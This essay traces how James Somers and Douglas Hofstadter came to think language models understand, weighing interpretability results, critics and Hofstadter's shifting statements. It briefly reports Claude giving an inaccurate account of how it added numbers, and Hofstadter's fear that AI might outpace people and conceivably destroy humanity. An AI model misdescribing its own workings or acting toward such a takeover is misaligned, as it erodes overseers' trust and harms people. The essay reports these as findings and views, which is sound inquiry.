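Somers's 2025 argument reuses some of his earlier material. In 2017, he wrote in MIT Technology Review that Paris − France + Italy lands near Rome, and soon afterwards called neural networks thoughtless. In 2025 he used the same sum to illustrate how analogy becomes "a matter of geometry". The sum can't explain why he changed his mind, since he already knew about it when he was a skeptic.

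Lindsey and colleagues offer better evidence of the same kind. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reached Austin partly through an internal step that represented Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. The Paris sum shows only that a person can find the relation between countries and capitals in a model's numbers, but here the model used such a relation to get its answer.

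Somers also reuses the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, which stood for Hofstadter's programs in the 2013 profile. In 2025 it stands for language models, which let scientists study thinking under controlled conditions. He adds that people could not explain exactly how birds take off and steer until well after the brothers had built a working airplane. In 2013 he had suspected that engineers would have to work out how people understand before they could build a machine that understands. He now thinks the machine may come first and help explain how people do it.

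In 2025 Somers made almost the same complaint about inefficient learning as before, but his example was words instead of hot dogs. He compared the trillions of words that GPT-4 was trained on with the few million it takes to make a child fluent. He also noted that a model's network stops changing after training. If a user mentions having a toddler, the chatbot saves a note and rereads it later, whereas a brain rewires itself. He expected progress to slow, as he had in 2013 and 2017.

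### Understanding without an inner life

Somers thinks people talk past each other because "thinking" can mean a stream of consciousness, step-by-step reasoning or simply grasping a situation. He claims only that ChatGPT grasps situations and does some reasoning. He believes it has no inner life but doesn't argue for this. One of Anthropic's results suggests that a model's descriptions of its own workings are poor evidence for or against an inner life. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, but they had seen it use a different method.

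The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, praised Somers for looking at how the models work and agreed that a fixed network can hold a great deal of understanding. But he stressed that a model in use doesn't plan, learn or want anything. Somers would probably accept most of that. The rhyme experiment is evidence against the claim that models never plan, though planning one line of verse is much less than having a lasting aim.

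The linguist Emily Bender (2026), who helped make "stochastic parrots" a common name for language models, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She describes language models as machines for generating synthetic text, and says that grouping them with chess programs and protein predictors creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She also says that discussions of AI can become incoherent unless people define their terms. Somers does fairly well by that standard, because he writes about one kind of system and says what he means by understanding. Protein predictors and Go programs are separate systems, but a single language model can translate, write code and identify a valve in a photograph. Bender's objection is stronger against his looser remarks about "intelligence".

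According to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a critical reply by rollofthedice2, Benjamin Riley raised another objection, from neuroscience, in The Verge. He argued that a system built on language can't think, because research by Evelina Fedorenko and others separates language from thought. Somers also cites Fedorenko, who uses language models to study how the brain handles language. But we can't infer from a separation in the human brain what a network has to learn in order to predict text. Claude, for example, learned to add while learning to predict text that included arithmetic.

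Kenneth Norman, a Princeton neuroscientist, worries that people have gone from real skepticism to "totally dropping their shields". Somers counts himself among them. The warning applies most to the last two steps of Somers's argument, where he relied on an interview and on Anthropic's unreviewed research. The mixed results on open models support Norman's concern.

### The reservations a year later

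Somers doesn't seem to have published anything more about AI in 2026, so his doubts are still the ones he set out in November 2025. He wrote that performance was flattening out as models grew, and called GPT-5 "merely incremental". He may still be right that making models bigger isn't always enough, since much of the later progress in code and mathematics came from reinforcement learning. But progress in coding, at least, didn't slow down. By November 2026, METR found that the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

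Somers also called everyday agents, the kind meant to book vacations or file taxes, a flop, which was fair at the time. OpenAI executives had promised that 2025 would bring agents that could fill out forms and reserve tables, and The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) looked back on those promises at the end of December. Within weeks, people were letting an agent called OpenClaw answer their email and schedule their meetings, according to RealClearBooks' *AI’s Blank Space* (2026). Some of them weren't computer experts, so there was clearly some demand for everyday agents, but this doesn't show how reliable the agents were.

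His boldest reservation was about a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that by 2027 there might be an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in fields such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing, with millions of copies working like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Somers called this timeline "science-fictional" because models weren't improving that fast. They have since improved quickly at coding, which weakens his reason. But that doesn't settle whether Amodei was right, because his prediction also covered biology and writing, and METR found that models still did worse on work that a computer can't check.

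## How closely does the change parallel Hofstadter's own?

In 2025 Somers wrote that his skepticism had been "rooted in" Hofstadter's, and that GPT-4 had then prompted Hofstadter's own "conversion moment". Hofstadter's public statements since 2018 partly support this account. But AI frightened him long before he thought it understood anything, and he kept some of his objections after he changed his mind.

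### Translation without ideas

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), written for *The Atlantic*, Hofstadter tested the new deep-learning version of Google's translator. One sentence described a couple who own everything in pairs: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars came out as "sa voiture" and the translation lost the distinction between his and hers. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that spelled out who owned what, but the program translated it back into English with everything belonging to a man.

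Hofstadter thought the program failed because it related words to other words and never to ideas. When a friend asked whether a database a million or a billion times larger would solve the problem, he said it wouldn't. Somers had made nearly the same forecast in 2013, and both men were wrong about several major languages.

Hofstadter has always regarded the brain as a very complicated machine, and he never said that machines couldn't, in principle, think. He dismissed as "facile nonsense" the idea that silicon is the wrong stuff for meaning. But he believed that thinking machines were extremely far off, and admitted that he fervently hoped so.

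Four years later he was still unimpressed. For *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, which *The Economist* published in June 2022, he and a colleague, David Bender, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 nonsense questions. GPT-3 answered that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. Aaronson (2022) reports in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Hofstadter, in emails that month, was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

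The test was weaker than Hofstadter made it sound. A question that assumes somebody moved the bridge encourages a text predictor to play along, so the answer may reflect the question's wording more than a lack of concepts. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, discusses prompts that give the model a stock response to nonsense, such as "Yo be real". *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an informal check in which GPT-4 correctly answered the questions it was given from Hofstadter's set. This suggests that his examples dated quickly.

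### From meaning to consciousness

By the following summer Hofstadter was saying something very different. In a podcast interview that Amy Jo Kim posted as *Doug Hofstadter* on June 29, 2023, he recalled a program he had written in the mid-1960s. It made sentences by taking random paths through a grammar and filling the slots with random words. Some of the results sounded fairly meaningful, and he had wondered how they differed from his own sentences. His answer led him to this argument:

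1. Symbols have meaning when they track things in the real world, coherently and consistently, over a long time. The words in his old program didn't track anything.
2. The words that systems like ChatGPT produce now do this to a great extent.
3. If there is meaning, there are ideas.
4. If there are ideas, there is thinking.
5. If there is thinking, there is some degree of consciousness.

He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows where today's systems are on it. He also acknowledged that they still produce nonsense. ChatGPT had recently offered a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1.

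Hofstadter had long believed the first step, which he discussed at length in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, but he changed his mind about the second. In 2018 he thought that statistics about words could only lead to more words. By 2023 he thought the output matched the world too closely for that to be the full explanation.

The later steps are weaker. A thermometer can track the temperature consistently for years without anyone thinking it has ideas, so having ideas must take more than tracking. Perhaps it also requires combining symbols to deal with new situations, which language models can do. The last step is harder to defend, and Hofstadter gave no separate argument for it. In *The Economist* he had written that even a system with genuinely flexible concepts wouldn't be conscious until it knew itself as well as a person does, which is what he means by a "strange loop". A year later he seemed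 to think that any thinking involved a little consciousness. He may have meant a much fainter kind of consciousness, but he didn't explain how the two views fit together.

The models' design also surprised Hofstadter, who told Kim that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. This was awkward for him because he had spent decades explaining the self as a loop. His description is slightly incomplete. Signals don't travel back through the layers, but there is a loop through the text, because a language model adds each token it produces to the text and then processes the longer text to choose the next one. Hofstadter concluded that he had been naive and that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had imagined.

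### The objections he kept

That July *The Atlantic* published an essay by Hofstadter that was much closer to his earlier skepticism. A reader had sent him GPT-4's account, written in his voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he called it "a travesty from top to bottom". According to excerpts in *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), Bach really got into the book because Hofstadter typed the word "FUGUE" on one of his dialogues on a whim, and only then thought of writing dialogues with the structure of Bach's music. He found "zero authenticity" in GPT-4's version.

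His larger worry in the essay was that people would treat systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities on it, and that this would undermine truth. That worry is compatible with believing that GPT-4 has ideas, since people with ideas also make things up. But The Decoder also quotes him describing a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed", and random chatter seems unlikely to track the world. Within about ten days, he had argued for machine thought and made something close to the opposite argument.

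Hofstadter's statements in 2025 were also mixed. That July, the AI critic Gary Marcus published a letter from him in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter was replying to a reader who thought chatbots had become conscious, and he had received dozens of such emails. He wrote that the chatbots' passages about recursion and awakening sounded like recycled science fiction, and that he found nothing in them resembling "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". Being an "I", he wrote, involves experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. He warned the reader about the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to assume that a program that handles words fluently must understand them. He had given readers of *The Atlantic* the same warning about Google Translate in 2018.

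Yet when Somers spoke to him for the essay published that November, Hofstadter said that the models boggled his mind and did things "very much like thinking", adding, "You could say they are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way." The letter was about texts in which chatbots claim to be conscious, whereas Somers was asking what the models can do in general. Most likely, by 2025 Hofstadter accepted that they think in some sense but didn't believe what they wrote about having a self. He seems never to have settled how much consciousness, if any, that kind of thinking involves.

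### An old fear and a newer judgment

Hofstadter described a gradual change of mind to Kim, whereas Somers's phrase "conversion moment" suggests that GPT-4 caused a sudden one. Hofstadter said that certain systems had begun to give him pause perhaps 20 years earlier, and that AI then reached, at an accelerating pace, goals he had thought unreachable. His examples were chess, Go, translation, answering difficult questions and writing poetry.

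Evidence of Hofstadter's change of mind dates from well before GPT-4, which matters because people often make such changes look more gradual in hindsight. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis with Hofstadter on analogy, describes a meeting he had in May 2014 with about 20 of Google's AI engineers. Several said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them to the field. "I am terrified," he told them. "Terrified." The meeting took place six months after Somers's profile of him appeared.

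Hofstadter's fear had started with chess and music. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence, and at Google he admitted he had been "dead wrong". A program called EMI, which composed in the style of famous composers, upset him more. At the Eastman School of Music he had a pianist play two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty mixed them up.

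According to Mitchell, Hofstadter mainly feared that creativity, emotion and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, so that a "bag of tricks" could account for what he valued most in people. He worried less that AI would be malicious or misused. If a small chip could trivialize minds like Chopin's, he told her, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about." He also feared that machines would overtake people and leave his children "in the dust", though he strongly doubted the theory behind such predictions.

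Hofstadter could dread machine understanding without believing that the machines of 2014 had it, and in his articles of 2018 and 2022 he denied that machines understood. After Deep Blue won, he concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had realized, which left his view of intelligence intact. Somers similarly wondered in 2018 whether chess was more like moving earth. Language was much harder to dismiss as mechanical, because Hofstadter had insisted that good translation depends on ideas.

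Somers is roughly right about when Hofstadter decided that machines were thinking, because Hofstadter moved from "cluelessly clueless" to his five-step argument between June 2022 and June 2023. But Somers leaves out Hofstadter's long period of dread beforehand. That dread makes the parallel less exact, because Somers took comfort in his skepticism, while Hofstadter was frightened despite holding much the same belief.

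### Two people with one theory

Both Somers and Hofstadter changed their view of machines while keeping their account of the mind. Somers read Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* in college in the 2000s, and it "electrified" him by treating the nature of thinking as a question with a real answer. He still accepts Hofstadter's theory that "seeing as" is the essence of thought, and argues that language models have a machine for "seeing as" at their core. Hofstadter told Somers, more vaguely, that current AI "confirms a lot of my ideas". The argument he gave Kim was about what makes symbols meaningful and didn't mention "seeing as".

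They had come to that view through different experiences. Hofstadter watched machines do one thing after another that he had believed they couldn't. Somers came to it by giving GPT-4 and its successors his own programming work. But in his 2023 essay, The Decoder reports, Hofstadter said he was baffled that so many insightful people, including friends of his, let "opaque computational systems perform intellectual tasks for them."

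Somers and Hofstadter disagree less about consciousness than the 2023 interview alone suggests. Somers doesn't believe ChatGPT has an inner life, and he can stop at Hofstadter's fourth step because he thinks most understanding is unconscious. Hofstadter went on to the fifth step, but his 2025 letter comes close to Somers's position.

Somers and Hofstadter differ most in how they feel about machine intelligence. Somers mourned his craft in 2023, but by 2025 he was mostly curious about what the models might reveal about the brain. He thought Hofstadter might be excited that researchers had perhaps found the mechanical account of thinking that Hofstadter had once wanted. Instead Hofstadter sounded "profoundly disappointed—and frightened". He said he had wanted to know the mechanisms of creativity when he was young, but now wanted them to remain a mystery. Somers ends the essay by suggesting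 that the secrets of thinking may be simpler than anyone expected, which is close to what Hofstadter had told Google he feared.

Hofstadter also expects much worse consequences. In 2023 he told Kim that AI might soon become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Part of him thought this was five years away and part of him thought 20, but he said he had no way of knowing. He thought it conceivable that the machines would destroy humanity. Around the same time, the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks quoted him as saying that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me". When the science writer John Horgan asked in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025) whether he still felt that way, Hofstadter said he did, about all of today's AI. In the 1990s he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity's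 machine successors would count as "us". He had later changed the year to 2093, and he now wondered about 2033.

Such fears come mostly from the people Somers interviews. He says he was surprised when one of them, the Princeton neuroscientist Uri Hasson, said that trying to understand the brain may have been "a colossal mistake for humanity". Somers himself writes that people's urgency when they discuss the race for superintelligence can seem "ungrounded, even silly". He recommends a "middle kind of skepticism" that takes the models seriously while recognizing that hard problems remain.

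Somers acknowledges that Hofstadter influenced his early doubts. It is much less clear whether Hofstadter's reversal helped to change Somers's mind. The dates allow it, since Hofstadter spoke out in the summer of 2023, while Somers was watching his friend Ben program with GPT-4, and Somers says that he came to share Hinton's faith in deep learning only "in the past year or two" before November 2025. But Somers gives his work as the reason, and his 2023 essay doesn't mention Hofstadter. He also writes that he had wondered whether Hofstadter would be excited by developments that Hofstadter had publicly called terrifying two years earlier. That may only be a way of setting up the scene, but if he really didn't know Hofstadter's view, Hofstadter's change of heart can hardly have prompted his own.
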